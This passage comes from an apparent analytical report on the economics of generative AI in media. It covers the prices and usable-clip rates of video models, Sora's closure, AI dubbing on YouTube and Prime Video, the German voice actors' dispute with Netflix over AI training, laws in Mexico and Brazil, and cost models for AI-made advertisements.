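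None of these rows compares prices at constant quality, as a forecaster needs. Veo 3.1 costs nearly as much as Veo 2 did but makes better video and adds sound. Veo 2's price is also an unreliable measure, because a newer model can probably match its quality for less. The right method is to set a standard, such as video that viewers like as much as Veo 2's, and find the cheapest model that meets it at each date. If Veo 3.1 Lite meets that standard, the price of such video fell at least tenfold. An acted scene with dialogue requires a higher standard, which Veo 2 could not meet because it did not generate sound.

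The choice of halving time can change a forecast by years. If the cost of generation has to fall to an eighth of its current level, that takes about a year with a halving time of four months and ten years with a halving time of 40 months.

The four-month rate did not last at Google either. At that rate, the cheapest price would have fallen to about 2 cents by mid-August 2026, but Veo 3.1 Lite still cost 5 cents then. Providers seem to change prices in occasional steps. For example, Google nearly halved the price of Veo 3 in September 2025 and had not changed it again eleven months later.

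### What a usable minute costs

If each shot takes seven attempts, a finished minute costs $168 to generate at $0.40 a second and $21 at $0.05, before any wages.

Attempts depend on s, the share of clips that are good enough to use. On average a shot needs 1/s of them. An editor may also need only part of a clip, because a model such as Veo 3.1, which makes 1080p video only in eight-second clips, charges for all eight seconds even when the shot lasts four. If u is the fraction of each good clip that ends up in the film, then

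generation cost per finished second = p / (s × u)

With seven attempts and half of each good clip unused, the $168 becomes $336.

Published figures for s are rough. 光锥智能 cites the brokerage BOC International, which reported that as many as 90 per cent of Seedance 2.0's clips are usable, up from an industry average of about 20 per cent. This compares one model's best case with an average across many models, and nobody seems to have published a controlled count from real productions. Whether a clip is usable also depends on the job, since one that suits a ten-second social media post may not match the previous shot in a drama.

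If the two figures are even roughly right, though, producers have saved more from better models than from lower prices. At 14 cents a second, a finished minute costs $42 to generate when one clip in five is usable and $9.33 when nine in ten are. Seedance 2.5 costs 50% more per second, but if nine in ten of its clips are usable, a finished minute costs $14, a third of the $42. A forecaster who followed only the list price would see the increase and miss the fall in the cost of usable video.

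Producers can save some money by changing how they work. According to 杨, they can draft a shot at low resolution with Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, correct the lighting or swap an object without regenerating the whole clip, and raise the resolution at the end. Some providers, including MiniMax, also waive the charge for failed generations, as invideo points out. The waiver probably covers technical failures but not clips with bad acting.

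Sorting the attempts takes time. Chinese studios have employed people solely for this work, under a job title that roughly means "card drawer", after video games in which players pay for random cards. They split a script into 15-second shots, generate each one repeatedly and rewrite the description until a version works. Suppose this work and the editing take five hours per finished minute, at $40 an hour. With seven attempts per shot, the total cost per finished minute is $368 when generation costs $0.40 a second and $221 when it costs $0.05. An 88 per cent fall in the list price therefore reduces the total by 40 per cent, and making generation free would save only another $21.

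The list price still matters to producers with very small budgets. Makers of short AI dramas told 光锥智能 that they rank their scripts and use the stronger models only for the best, and that even then those models cost more than they can afford.

### Quality in blind rankings

The best-known rankings of video models use blind comparisons and the same kind of rating as the speech rankings. According to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026), by November 2026 sound was standard, clips usually ran to 15 or 30 seconds, and a model whose weights anyone can download was in the top three.

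Price is a poor predictor of position in these rankings. On LM Arena's text-to-video ranking, OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro scored 1,369 and Grok Imagine 1.0 scored 1,362. Under the rating formula, that gap means viewers would prefer Sora's clip 51 per cent of the time, but Sora's video cost $30 a minute, compared with $4.20 for Grok's.

Models also lose the top rank quickly. Grok Imagine ranked first in both main categories at Artificial Analysis, another ranking, when it came out in early 2026. In late November, MAGI-2 ranked first at turning images into video. A forecast that assumes today's best quality will keep costing today's highest price is likely to be out of date within months.

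### Whether viewers can tell

As with speech, researchers have also mixed generated and real clips and asked people which is which.

Sarfraz and colleagues showed 87 people 36 silent clips of about ten seconds each, half of them real. Participants were right 60 per cent of the time. They identified 79 per cent of the AI clips animated from a still image, 49 per cent of those that extended the edges of real footage, and only 43 per cent of those generated from text alone. They also mistook 36 per cent of the real clips for AI, only 7 percentage points below the rate for text-generated clips.

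The experiment cannot show that text-generated video is inherently more convincing than animated images, because the researchers used Google's Veo 3 for the former and LTX-Video for the latter. The designers also chose the best of several attempts at each clip, as a producer would, so the cost of achieving the 43 per cent result includes the discarded attempts.

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, run in November 2025 with 973 American adults. Each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, nine of them generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. On average, participants correctly judged whether a clip was real or generated 62.5 per cent of the time, with individual scores from 22 to 100 per cent. A few viewers will therefore probably recognise even a convincing clip as generated, and they can tell everyone else.

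*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) used more than 16,000 generated clips from nine models, with three reviewers for each. Reviewers were right 60.3 per cent of the time on generated clips and 71.9 per cent on real ones, with "uncertain" counted as a wrong answer. The results varied widely between models.

Across the three experiments, people did only slightly better than chance at spotting fakes. They were looking for fakes, which people watching an advertisement usually aren't, so ordinary viewers may notice less. But the first two experiments removed the sound, and none tested whether a character could hold an audience through a long scene. Viewers may find the acting dull even if they don't identify a clip as AI.

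### What fails over long scenes

A longer shot has more chances to go wrong. If 90 per cent of five-second clips are free of faults and faults are equally likely at any moment, the chance of a clean take lasting T seconds is

s(T) = 0.9^(T/5)

That gives a 53 per cent chance of success for a 30-second take and 8 per cent for a two-minute take. Longer takes also waste more footage when they fail, so a successful two-minute take would need about 25 minutes of generated video.

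Producers can avoid this by cutting between short shots, as films usually do, but they then have to keep the shots consistent. Stitching clips together can introduce changes in movement and style, according to gen-ai.news' *Google Releases Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026). This happens partly because the software uses so little of the earlier footage. Google's earlier models extended a scene using only its final second, but Omni 1.1 can use ten seconds, according to Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*. When the software used only one second, a woman who turned away from the camera for two seconds could turn back with a different face. Using ten seconds should prevent that, but it won't keep her kitchen window in the same place when the story returns there twenty minutes later. Producers therefore supply pictures of each character and set for every clip, and somebody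 has to check the clips.

Voices also change between shots. In some Chinese AI dramas, a character sounds like a domineering boss in one shot and has a flat synthetic voice in the next. Vidu Q4 accepts up to three reference recordings to keep voices consistent.

AI-generated movement can look natural without being what the user asked for. The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (January 2026) reported that none of the leading platforms had produced the dances its journalists requested. Newer models may do better. A choreographer needs particular steps, so a clip with different ones is useless to her, even if viewers would rate it highly for realism.

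The 30-second limit is recent. 爱范儿's testers gave MAGI-2 a single picture and asked for an unbroken 30-second car chase along a Miami beach, a type of shot that usually exposes faults. They saw almost no major problems. This was one of a few demonstrations by people with early access, so it can't tell us how often the model succeeds.

Even at 30 seconds a clip, a 90-minute film needs at least 180 clips. The video model receives instructions for one clip at a time and has no record of the plot beyond what the producer supplies. A writer or another piece of software has to keep track of earlier events, such as a character breaking her arm an hour before the current scene.

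### Whether prices cover costs: the closure of Sora

If providers are selling below cost to win customers, today's list prices may not last. OpenAI's withdrawal from the market is a partial test of this. The company previewed its video model, Sora, in February 2024, released an app for it in September 2025, and announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close both the app and the developer service. The app closed on 26 April, and developers had until 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

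Sora was losing about $1 million a day, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Daily users had peaked at around a million and then fallen by more than half. But app users could make about five ten-second videos a day for free, and losses on free videos are weak evidence of whether the price for paying developers was too low.

Cost per clip is a more useful comparison. Windows Central quotes an estimate that the analyst Deepak Mathivanan gave to Forbes. He assumed that a ten-second clip needed 40 minutes of processing on a GPU, the type of chip that runs such models, at just under $2 an hour, or about $1.30 in total. OpenAI charged developers $1 for the clip, or $3 for one from Sora 2 Pro, so on these figures it lost about 30 cents on each basic clip. Forbes, however, took the $1 price as a sign that the estimate was about right, assuming that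 OpenAI was not yet adding a profit margin. Because Forbes used the price to check the estimate, the estimate is weak evidence that the price was below cost.

Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* reports that Forbes also put the app's total cost at about $15 million a day, in a calculation that started from 4.5 million users. The Journal's figure is about $1 million a day. At $1.30 each, that would pay for about 770,000 clips a day, or one and a half for each of 500,000 users. Forbes may therefore have estimated the cost of a single clip reasonably but greatly overestimated how many people made them.

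OpenAI reportedly moved Sora's computing capacity to a model for coding and business customers. Its spokesperson cited growing demand for computing power, according to CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*, and Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) describes a shortage across all the leading AI companies. On Mathivanan's figures, a basic Sora clip earned $1.50 per hour of GPU time. If a coding customer would pay $5 for the same hour, a company short of chips should stop selling video, even if the price of video covers the cost of renting them.

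Sora also faced copyright disputes and worries inside OpenAI that low-quality videos would harm the brand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. By the time of the announcement, Sora 2 Pro was 19th in the Artificial Analysis text-to-video ranking. An expensive, low-ranked product can fail in a market where other companies make money.

Asplund's *Why Sora failed* describes ByteDance and Google as cash-generating giants to which OpenAI is leaving much of the market. Such companies can afford to sell video at a loss for years, so their prices could stay low without covering costs. Since Sora closed, ByteDance has charged more for its new model and Google has charged less.

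Sand.ai's price may prove more informative, because the company plans to release MAGI-2's weights. If the licence allows it, any firm with enough chips could then sell video from the same model, and competition should push the price towards the cost of computing, which is probably falling. Analysts quoted in *Is OpenAI's Sora Really Burning $15 Million a Day?* thought video models could become five times as efficient within a year, which would reduce Mathivanan's $1.30 to 26 cents. Google now charges 70 cents for ten seconds of Omni 1.2 Flash. Models differ in how much computing they need, but that price does not look obviously unsustainable.

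Producers also risk losing access to a model. Disney had planned to use Sora for marketing, special effects and planning scenes before filming, and to invest up to $1 billion in OpenAI. Sora's closure effectively ended the partnership. Developers had six months' notice, but a film can easily take longer to make. A producer halfway through one would have to recreate its characters in another model and might have to replace finished scenes that no longer matched. The full cost of using a model includes this risk, which can rise while the list price falls.

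## Dubbing films, series and online video

Dubbing changes only the speech in a performance that has already been filmed. People who post videos online and companies that distribute drama can buy much the same AI dubbing tools. Millions of YouTube channels now have automatic dubs, but streaming services have withdrawn several AI dubs of films and series after viewers ridiculed them.

### How a dub is made

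For a human dub, the distributor sends a dubbing company the film, the script and a soundtrack with the music and effects but no dialogue. A translator then writes lines that a voice actor can speak in the time available. *How, When, and Why to Use AI* (Bernabo, 2025) describes how Jesús Vallejo, a translator in Mexico City, worked on an American television episode. He played a line, drafted the Spanish and spoke it over the picture to see whether it fitted. Words with m, b or p need particular care because the on-screen actor's lips visibly close on those sounds.

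Vallejo also adapted cultural references. When a character mentioned the Amish and apple butter, he wrote about Mennonites and cheese, because Latin American viewers know Mennonites as cheese sellers. Dubbing professionals whom Bernabo met at MIPCOM, a television trade fair, usually treated translation, cultural adaptation and lip synchronisation as three separate jobs, and thought a translator who could do all three at once was rare. Separating the jobs makes it easier to give translation to software and leave the rest to people.

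A director casts the voices and coaches the actors until the words, timing and emotion fit. The actors often record alone, a few seconds of film at a time. An editor corrects small timing errors. A mixer then adjusts the voices so that a shout from across a street sounds distant, and someone watches the whole result.

AI dubbing involves similar steps. Speech recognition software transcribes the dialogue and marks who speaks when, a language model translates it, and a voice model generates the new speech using stock voices or clones of the original actors' voices. If the distributor has no separate music and effects track, another program has to remove the original dialogue from the soundtrack.

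Translations are often longer than the original, so the generated speech may not fit the time a line lasts on screen. Software can speed it up, but a two-second line whose German version takes 2.6 seconds has to run 1.3 times as fast, which will probably sound rushed. A shorter translation would fit but may lose a joke or a detail of the plot.

Mistakes also accumulate from one stage of dubbing to the next. If the software transcribed 98 per cent of lines correctly, translated 95 per cent of those well and delivered 95 per cent of the good translations convincingly, about 88 per cent of lines would be right. In a film with 1,000 lines, somebody would have to find and repair about 116.

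### What each step costs

The software for each step of dubbing has been cheap for years. In 2023, OpenAI opened its Whisper transcription service at 0.6 cents a minute, and Google charged $20 per million characters for translation. A 90-minute film with 9,000 words of dialogue, or about 54,000 characters, would have cost 54 cents to transcribe and $1.08 to translate. Generating the speech for every line four times would have added between about $3 and $48, depending on the voice service.

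The costs of human dubbing are harder to set out because union terms cover only part of the job. SAG-AFTRA's *Netflix Dubbing Agreement Overview*, for example, concerns the recording of English and Spanish dialogue. The table below therefore uses assumed figures to break down the costs of the hypothetical 90-minute film that illustrated the threshold rule.

| Step | Human dub | AI dub, human work only |
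|---|---|---|
| Translation and adaptation | $1,500 | $900 |
| Casting and directing | $1,000 | $500 |
| Actors | $3,500 | none |
| Studio and recording engineer | $1,500 | none |
| Timing | $600 | $900 |
| Mix | $600 | $600 |
| Final check | $300 | $700 |
| Total | $9,000 | $3,600 |

Including $180 for generation, the AI dub costs $3,780 before any complaints. That saves $5,220, mostly on actors and the studio. A company that uses software only to draft the translation saves $600 on these figures and still hires every actor. Bernabo found that established dubbing companies were increasingly using AI in this limited way, while newer ones such as Papercup and Deepdub had built their business around AI.

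Comparing costs is enough if both dubs earn the same, as the threshold rule assumes, but a worse dub may earn less. Let R_H be the revenue from a human dub and R_A the revenue from an AI dub, with C_H and C_A as their full costs. Where a human dub would be profitable, the distributor does better with AI only if

C_H − C_A > R_H − R_A

The left side is the saving and the right side is the revenue lost to the poorer dub. If the human dub would bring in $20,000, a saving of $5,220 can make up for losing 26 per cent of that revenue. If it would bring in $1 million, the human dub is the better choice if the poorer dub would lose more than about half of one per cent.

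This fits what Bernabo heard in her interviews. A representative of the dubbing company Transperfect told her that AI suited markets where a dub had to be "just good enough", and that a full human process did not always make sense for a small audience. Others thought it inappropriate to rely heavily on AI for an American blockbuster in a major market. Her interviewees had jobs to protect, and Bernabo argues that such shared beliefs help protect them. Her fieldwork ended in 2023, so they were describing much weaker systems than today's when they said software could not express passion.

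### Online video

YouTube offers creators free automatic dubbing. It extended the tool to hundreds of thousands of channels in December 2024 and has since opened it to everyone, in 27 languages. In December 2025, an average of more than 6 million people a day watched at least ten minutes of automatically dubbed video, according to YouTube's *Unlocking a global audience with auto dubbing*. In eight languages, the software tries to reproduce the speaker's emotion and energy, and YouTube is testing a feature that alters lip movements to match the dubbed speech.

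YouTube (2026) reported that millions of channels were using the tool by May 2026, but the company was still quoting the December audience figure. We can therefore infer little from the number of channels about how much people watch.

Six million viewers a day is a small audience for YouTube. The company has long reported more than two billion logged-in viewers a month. Six million is 0.3 per cent of two billion, but this understates the share because the monthly total includes people who visit only once or twice. Viewing time is a better comparison. At ten minutes each, 6 million people would watch a million hours a day, while YouTube said in 2025 that people watched more than a billion hours a day on television sets alone. Even at an hour each, dubbed video would account for less than 0.6 per cent of all viewing. These estimates leave out people who watched less than ten minutes.

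Some of the 6 million viewers may not have asked for a dub, because YouTube chooses the language from a viewer's watch history. It added a preferred-language setting for people who would rather hear the original. The ten-minute minimum probably excludes most viewers who switched the dub off straight away.

Very few of these videos would ever have had a human dub. An automatic dub pays for itself with the first view, but at the invented film's rate of $100 a minute, a human dub of a ten-minute video into one language costs $1,000. If a thousand views in that language earn the creator $2, the human dub needs 500,000 extra views to pay for itself, and most videos never get that many in any language.

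Automatic dubbing could replace paid dubbing work mainly on the largest channels. Jimmy Donaldson, who runs the MrBeast channel, has paid well-known voice actors to dub his videos. A language school or a company with training videos might also have paid for dubbing. To measure substitution, a forecaster would need to know how many channels had human dubs before they turned on automatic ones, but YouTube doesn't publish that figure.

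Creators don't have to pay for the other steps either. YouTube's product manager for dubbing said there was little to do after setting it up. Most creators can't check a dub in a language they don't speak, so they presumably accept mistakes that a film distributor would pay someone to correct. YouTube advises them to speak clearly and avoid overlapping speech, which should prevent some transcript errors. Its software skips music and videos without speech, and creators can turn dubbing off or upload their own dubs.

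### Amazon's experiments with drama

In March 2025, Amazon's Prime Video began a pilot that used software to dub 12 licensed films and series, including *El Cid: La Leyenda*, into English or Latin American Spanish, with localisation professionals checking the results. Amazon said that none of the titles would otherwise have been dubbed. If so, the pilot expanded output and created some work for the checkers, though only Amazon can know what it would have done without the software.

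The company's next AI dubs attracted far more attention. In November 2025, viewers noticed that Prime Video listed "AI beta" dubs in English and Latin American Spanish for the anime series *Banana Fish* and *Pet* and the film *No Game, No Life Zero*, as Hodgkins reported in *Amazon Streamed AI English Dubs on Banana Fish*. *Vinland Saga* had one in Spanish. Viewers began posting about the English dubs on a Friday, and by the following Wednesday Amazon had removed all the AI dubs except the Spanish one for *Vinland Saga*.

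Clips from the AI dub of *Banana Fish* spread quickly because the voices showed almost no emotion in dramatic scenes. The voice actor Daman Mills called the dub an insult to performers in a post that received 14,000 likes, according to Engadget's *Amazon halts AI anime dub 'beta' after widespread ridicule*. He argued that the cost of a human dub would hardly matter to companies of this size, and that a series first shown in 2018 needed no rushed release. The figures above support his point about cost, since 24 half-hour episodes would come to $72,000 even at $100 a minute.

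It is less clear whether the dubs took work from anyone. Prime Video had shown *Banana Fish* with subtitles for more than seven years, so Amazon evidently did not consider an English dub urgent. *No Game, No Life Zero* already had an English dub by human actors. The distributor Sentai Filmworks had shown that version in American cinemas in 2017, and Prime Video's credits still listed its cast. Amazon may have avoided licensing that recording by using an AI dub, but the actors had already done the work.

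Rights may have been a problem too. Kadokawa, a Japanese company that Hodgkins contacted about the film, said it had not approved an AI dub "in any form", and Sentai said it had not known about the dub in advance. A distributor that streams an AI dub without its partners' agreement risks losing future licences as well as drawing complaints from viewers.

Amazon did not explain why the Spanish *Vinland Saga* dub stayed. It may have been better than the others, or it may have attracted less ridicule, since most of the widely shared clips were in English. If a company removes dubs only when people complain, it will keep bad ones in languages where nobody complains.

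The complaints spread to German dubbing in July 2026. According to RTL's *„Ich sollte da gestorben haben“* (2026), viewers and dubbing professionals suspected that software had generated the German soundtrack of *Deadly Patient*, a Prime Video thriller, and Amazon took the film offline. RTL's title quotes a line from the dub that uses the wrong German auxiliary verb and means roughly "I was supposed to have died there". Leclere's *KI-Einsatz im Streaming* (2026) describes the soundtrack as an AI dub and calls it mercilessly bad. Amazon denied responsibility for the soundtrack, according to *Mit KI synchronisiert* (2026).

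A better voice would not have fixed that line, because the mistake was in the text. Any German speaker who read the script would have noticed it, and three hours of reading at $40 an hour would have cost $120. The dub's supplier apparently saved money on checking, and the film was removed from Prime Video as a result. The Nordic streaming company Viaplay also withdrew an AI-generated German dub of the Polish crime series *Murderesses*.

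News coverage gives a biased picture of the quality of AI dubs, because a dub that viewers accept without noticing doesn't become a story. The withdrawals show that some distributors misjudged what audiences would tolerate, but they don't show what share of AI dubs fail. Listening tests on short clips don't reveal that share either.

### The German dispute with Netflix

German viewers are used to hearing the same actor dub a foreign star in film after film. They notice when the voice changes, which gives established dubbing actors bargaining power. In 2026, many of these actors refused to work for Netflix because of a contract clause about AI.

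The clause came from an April 2025 agreement between Netflix and the actors' union Bundesverband Schauspiel (BFFS). BFFS's *Netflix-KI-Regelung Synchron-Schauspiel* (2025) contains rules for the standard contract between dubbing studios and actors. Netflix may digitally edit a performance as long as the dialogue stays essentially as written or recorded. It needs an actor's separate, explicit consent to use a digital replica of her voice for a role she wasn't hired for. It also needs that consent for a synthetic voice generated from her recordings, even if the voice doesn't resemble any identifiable person's.

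The dispute arose over another paragraph, in which the actor consents to Netflix using her recordings to work with AI systems, optimise them and improve their quality. The paragraph does not contain the word "training", but improving a voice model with recordings would normally mean training it. The agreement requires no separate consent for this use and sets no payment for it. According to Reuters' *German voice actors boycott Netflix over AI training concerns* (2026), the union told its members that it had deliberately left pay out because there were no reference points for a fair rate and it did not want to fix an unfavourable one.

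The two provisions may conflict. Suppose Netflix trains a voice model on recordings of a thousand actors and generates a voice that resembles none of them. Read literally, the agreement requires all thousand to consent before that voice can play a role. But an actor who can't hear herself in the voice has no obvious way of knowing that her recordings were used to make it. heise online's *Netflix Dubbing* reports the union's view that the consent rule protects actors more than the law does. Spirit Legal, a law firm working for actors who oppose the clause, argued that the vague paragraph on improving AI systems could undermine that rule.

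Those opponents belong mainly to the Verband Deutscher Sprecher:innen (VDS), an association of professional voice actors. It has fewer than 700 members, while BFFS has more than 4,300 but also represents screen and stage actors.

Netflix introduced the new contracts at the start of 2026, and actors began refusing work in January. Anna-Sophia Lumpe, who chairs the VDS, told Reuters that a large majority of voice actors would not accept the terms, though she had no exact figures. The association later put the share at two-thirds. Schock (2026) points out in *Netflix zahlt Sprechern mehr, der KI-Streit bleibt* that nobody has independently checked this estimate.

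Netflix told the actors in a letter that they had misunderstood how it intended to use the recordings. According to Lumpe, Netflix also warned in the letter that it would show programmes in Germany with subtitles instead of dubs if the boycott continued. In another letter, to the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk, Netflix said it did not plan to automate voices without explicit consent. Fontana (2026), in *Netflix, AI and dubbing artists*, also quotes Till Völger, a BFFS board member, who said Netflix had promised not to use fully automated dubbing.

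Fontana asks why Netflix needs the recordings if it keeps that promise, and finds no answer. Netflix could use them for less ambitious tools, such as software that corrects a mispronounced word or checks the timing of a line. It could also be securing rights for a product it might want in five years. The actors can't tell from the clause which it intends, and if they give the rights away for nothing, they may not be able to put a price on them later.

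Actors who refused soon lost parts. In *Stranger Things: Tales From '85*, new actors replaced Peter Flechtner and Carlotta Pahl as the German voices of Hopper and Eleven, and viewers complained under the trailer, according to heise online's *Dispute over AI clause*. Netflix also changed German voices in *Lupin* and *The Diplomat* (German title: *Diplomatische Beziehungen*), according to *Netflix schafft sich ab* (Peters, 2026). Several Netflix originals appeared without any German soundtrack.

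Natascha Geisler, who had dubbed Jennifer Lopez since 2000, told TV-Media in *Ärger mit Netflix* that she had lost several jobs. She had offered to work for Netflix again without the clause and received no reply. AI led to her loss of work, but other actresses now take the parts, so a survey question about losing a job to a synthetic voice would miss her. An estimate of AI's effect on Geisler's earnings would include the loss, while a count of all German voice actors' bookings would show no change where a colleague took the job. When a programme is released without a German track, the profession as a whole loses work, although no synthetic voice has replaced anyone.

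The two organisations also commissioned opposing legal opinions. Spirit Legal concluded in February that central clauses were invalid or unlawful. BFFS then asked the copyright scholar Artur-Axel Wandtke to review that opinion, and he found that its main conclusions rested on incorrect legal premises. His review, *Gutachterliche Ueberpruefung des Gutachtens von Spitit Legal* (Wandtke, 2026), covers only the points the law firm raised and is not a full assessment of the contract. Each side paid for the opinion that supports it, so a decision by a regulator or court will carry more weight than either.

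BFFS accuses the boycott's supporters of pressuring insecure actors into refusing work. It says these actors will lose fees and bonuses but won't stop AI. Schock reports that BFFS still advises its members to work for Netflix. The VDS replies that consent means little if an actor who withholds it gets no more jobs.

In September 2026, the VDS asked Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, to investigate whether Netflix was abusing its market position. Several actors complained separately to the data protection authority in Berlin. They question whether consent to AI training is voluntary and whether it may extend to old recordings, according to *Netflix unter Druck* (Hesse, 2026). An earlier legal opinion had also criticised a transfer of rights for at least 50 years. Netflix said the complaint "lacked merit" (Crofts, 2026, *Netflix faces German complaints over AI voice training*).

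Matti Klemm, the German voice of Jason Momoa, announced in November that he would sue Netflix. He had asked the company what personal data it held about him, and the VDS says the answer showed it had already trained AI systems on his recordings without his knowledge or consent. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties organisation, is supporting the case and expected to file it by the end of the year. Netflix told the news agency dpa that its use of AI complied with the law but did not comment on the planned lawsuit, according to Börse Online.

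The lawsuit could matter more than the boycott. If a court found that Netflix needed consent for past training, the company might have to pay for recordings it had already used, and other firms would face the same claim. If Netflix won, actors who refused the new clause could not be sure that their refusal protected recordings made under older contracts.

Later in November, Netflix and BFFS agreed on higher bonuses. From January 2027, the annual fund for successful German dubs will rise from €475,000 to €750,000, and Netflix will contribute to actors' pensions for dubs it commissions. *Netflix調高德語配音分潤 未設防AI訓練再掀產業爭議* (林, 2026) notes that the agreement leaves AI training unresolved.

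The sums are modest once divided. Schock says the fund goes to the year's 15 most successful series and 15 most successful films. Series receive 82.5 per cent of the money, so the average is €41,250 per series and €8,750 per film, shared by everyone in the dubbing cast. The most successful series would receive about €71,000. Actors can earn a bonus only by working for Netflix, so the agreement makes refusing the clause more expensive.

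### New laws in Mexico and Brazil

Mexico has legislated on some of these questions. Studios often make a single Spanish dub for all of Latin America to save money, so rules for recordings made in Mexico can affect what viewers hear in many other countries.

Amendments to Mexico's labour and copyright laws took effect on 15 May 2026 and expressly cover voice actors. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, contracts must now state the conditions for using a performer's voice, including with AI, and the pay for that use. Consent must be specific, any further use requires new permission and payment, and courts must interpret unclear contracts in the performer's favour. Companies also need written permission to generate an identifiable clone or imitation of a voice. Parody and satire are exempt unless they replace the performer professionally or risk confusing the audience.

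Such rules would probably make a vague clause like the one in the German contracts much harder to rely on. But the Mexican requirement for permission to clone a voice applies to identifiable voices, so a distributor who uses a stock voice that resembles nobody may not need permission. The law therefore raises the full cost of cloning a known actor more than the cost of an anonymous AI dub, and could encourage distributors to choose the latter. The agreement between Netflix and BFFS, by contrast, covers even unrecognisable voices if software generates them from an actor's recordings.

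Brazil's proposal focuses on AI training. The Senate passed a general AI bill, number 2338/2023, in December 2024. That version would let holders of copyright and performers' rights forbid the use of their work in commercial AI development, and would require developers to pay for the protected work they used. It would also require AI systems to respect people's rights in their image and voice.

Paying performers for the use of their recordings in training would have little effect on the cost of a dub, because the developer can spread the payment over all its customers. If a company paid performers $10 million and sold 100 million minutes of dubbing, the payment would add 10 cents a minute, or $9 for a 90-minute film. A right to refuse such use could have a larger effect. If the best actors withheld their recordings, the software might produce worse performances, and distributors couldn't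 fix that by paying a higher price.

### Changing the picture and keeping the voice

AI dubbing does not have to replace the actor. For the American release of *Watch the Skies*, a Swedish science fiction film that opened in cinemas there in May 2025, the Swedish cast re-recorded their own lines in English, and software from Flawless altered their lip movements to match. The American Translators Association's *When AI Doesn’t Replace Jobs* (2025) presents the film as a case in which AI left people in work.

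The Swedish actors gained extra recording sessions, and the film still needed an English script. American voice actors may have lost a booking, but only if the distributor would otherwise have hired them instead of releasing the film with subtitles. The method depends on the cast being able to act in the target language. A Swedish cast can probably manage English, but the same actors are unlikely to be able to record Japanese and Portuguese versions.

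Visual dubbing can also support local voice actors, if the distributor still hires them. Prime Video now uses AI to match actors' mouths to the dubbed dialogue in a series, according to TechSpot's *Amazon's Prime Video is using AI to make dubbed actors' mouths match* (2026). If this makes a dub more pleasant to watch, more viewers may choose it over subtitles, which would raise the revenue from a human recording. The translator also gains some freedom, since a line no longer needs an m or a p where the original actor's lips closed.

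### Whether the threshold predicted adoption

For online video, the threshold rule correctly predicted who would adopt automatic dubbing. Human dubbing cost far more than most videos could earn, and creators adopted automatic dubbing in large numbers once it cost almost nothing. The rule would have predicted the date poorly, because generated speech was already cheap in 2018, but YouTube did not offer automatic dubbing widely until the end of 2024. In the meantime, translation and voices improved, and YouTube connected the steps so that creators no longer had to run each one separately. Very little of this adoption was substitution, since hardly any of the videos had a budget for actors.

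A simple cost comparison would have predicted a general switch to AI dubbing for drama, which has not happened. The hypothetical film is cheaper to dub with AI unless complaints are likely, yet Netflix still hires people for German dubs and has released programmes without a German track during a dispute with them over consent. The rule works better when it includes lost revenue. It then predicts that titles with small audiences will get AI dubs first, and Amazon began with titles it said it would not otherwise have dubbed. It also helps to explain the trouble with *Banana Fish*, whose fans cared a great deal about the performances.

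Some of the switch to machines may be hard to see from outside, because dubbing companies don't have to announce that a machine drafted the translation. A translator who now corrects drafts for $900 instead of writing a script for $1,500 has lost income even though every actor in the credits is human. Forecasts based only on voice work will leave out this loss.

None of these calculations includes the revenue a distributor loses when the voices get worse. Netflix may already be able to estimate part of that loss. In *Lupin*, German viewers heard familiar characters with unfamiliar human voices, and Netflix can compare how many of them kept watching with the numbers in countries where the voices stayed the same. If few Germans stopped watching, established actors have less bargaining power than they hoped, whether the alternative is other actors or, eventually, software.

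## Advertising: commercials, models and presenters

Viewers choose to watch a dubbed series, but they see most advertisements because companies pay to have them shown. Generated video reduces the cost of making an advertisement but not the cost of showing it, which is often much higher.

### What AI removes from the budget

The table below breaks down the costs of an invented 30-second commercial for American streaming services and an invented one-day fashion shoot. The commercial has two actors on union terms. SAG-AFTRA's *2025 Commercials Contracts* (2025) gives the rate for a year's streaming use as $10,000 per actor, plus 23.5 per cent for pensions and health insurance. The session fee for the day of filming counts towards the $10,000 and is set here at $850. All other figures are assumptions.

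| | Filmed commercial | AI commercial | Fashion shoot | AI fashion images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea and planning | $40,000 | $40,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Actors or models, for the day | $1,700 | none | $4,000 | none |
| Actors or models, for use and reuse | $23,000 | none | $3,000 | none |
| Director, photographer and crew | $90,000 | $45,000 | $6,000 | $1,500 |
| Location, sets, costumes and travel | $70,000 | none | $2,500 | none |
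| Equipment or generation | $25,000 | $2,000 | $500 | $100 |
| Editing, sound and retouching | $40,000 | $40,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Legal checks and approval | $10,000 | $15,000 | $1,000 | $1,400 |
| Total | $299,700 | $142,000 | $20,000 | $7,000 |

AI saves $157,700 on the commercial, but only about a sixth of that would have gone to the actors. Most of the rest would have gone to the crew, the location and the people who build sets and make costumes.

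Actors earn most of their income from a commercial through fees for its use rather than for the day of filming. An advertiser that runs it for a second year pays each actor another fee, but pays nothing more for a synthetic performer. AI therefore saves more money the longer a commercial runs.

The AI commercial's $45,000 crew budget pays for a director and a few AI artists. A clothing company that uses AI images still has to photograph each garment, and someone has to check details in the generated images, such as whether a jacket has the right number of buttons.

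Now suppose the company spends $3 million on showing the commercial. The saving is 53 per cent of the production budget but less than 5 per cent of the whole campaign, and a slightly less persuasive advertisement could cancel it out. Let M be the spending on media, S the saving on production, and d the proportion by which the AI version is less effective. To get the same response, the company would have to spend M / (1 − d) on media, so the AI version pays only if

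d < S / (M + S)

The limit is 5 per cent with these figures, but 33 per cent for a local business that saves $10,000 on production and spends $20,000 on media. Based on cost alone, small advertisers should therefore switch first, as should distributors with small audiences in dubbing.

### What the surveys of advertisers measure

The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a US trade body for online advertising, surveys companies and agencies that buy video advertisements. In early 2025, half of those surveyed were using generative AI to make video advertisements, according to *Half of US Buyers are Using Generative AI* (Cross-Kovoor, 2025). A year later, nearly two in three were, according to the IAB's *Business Outcomes Are Just the Beginning* (2026).

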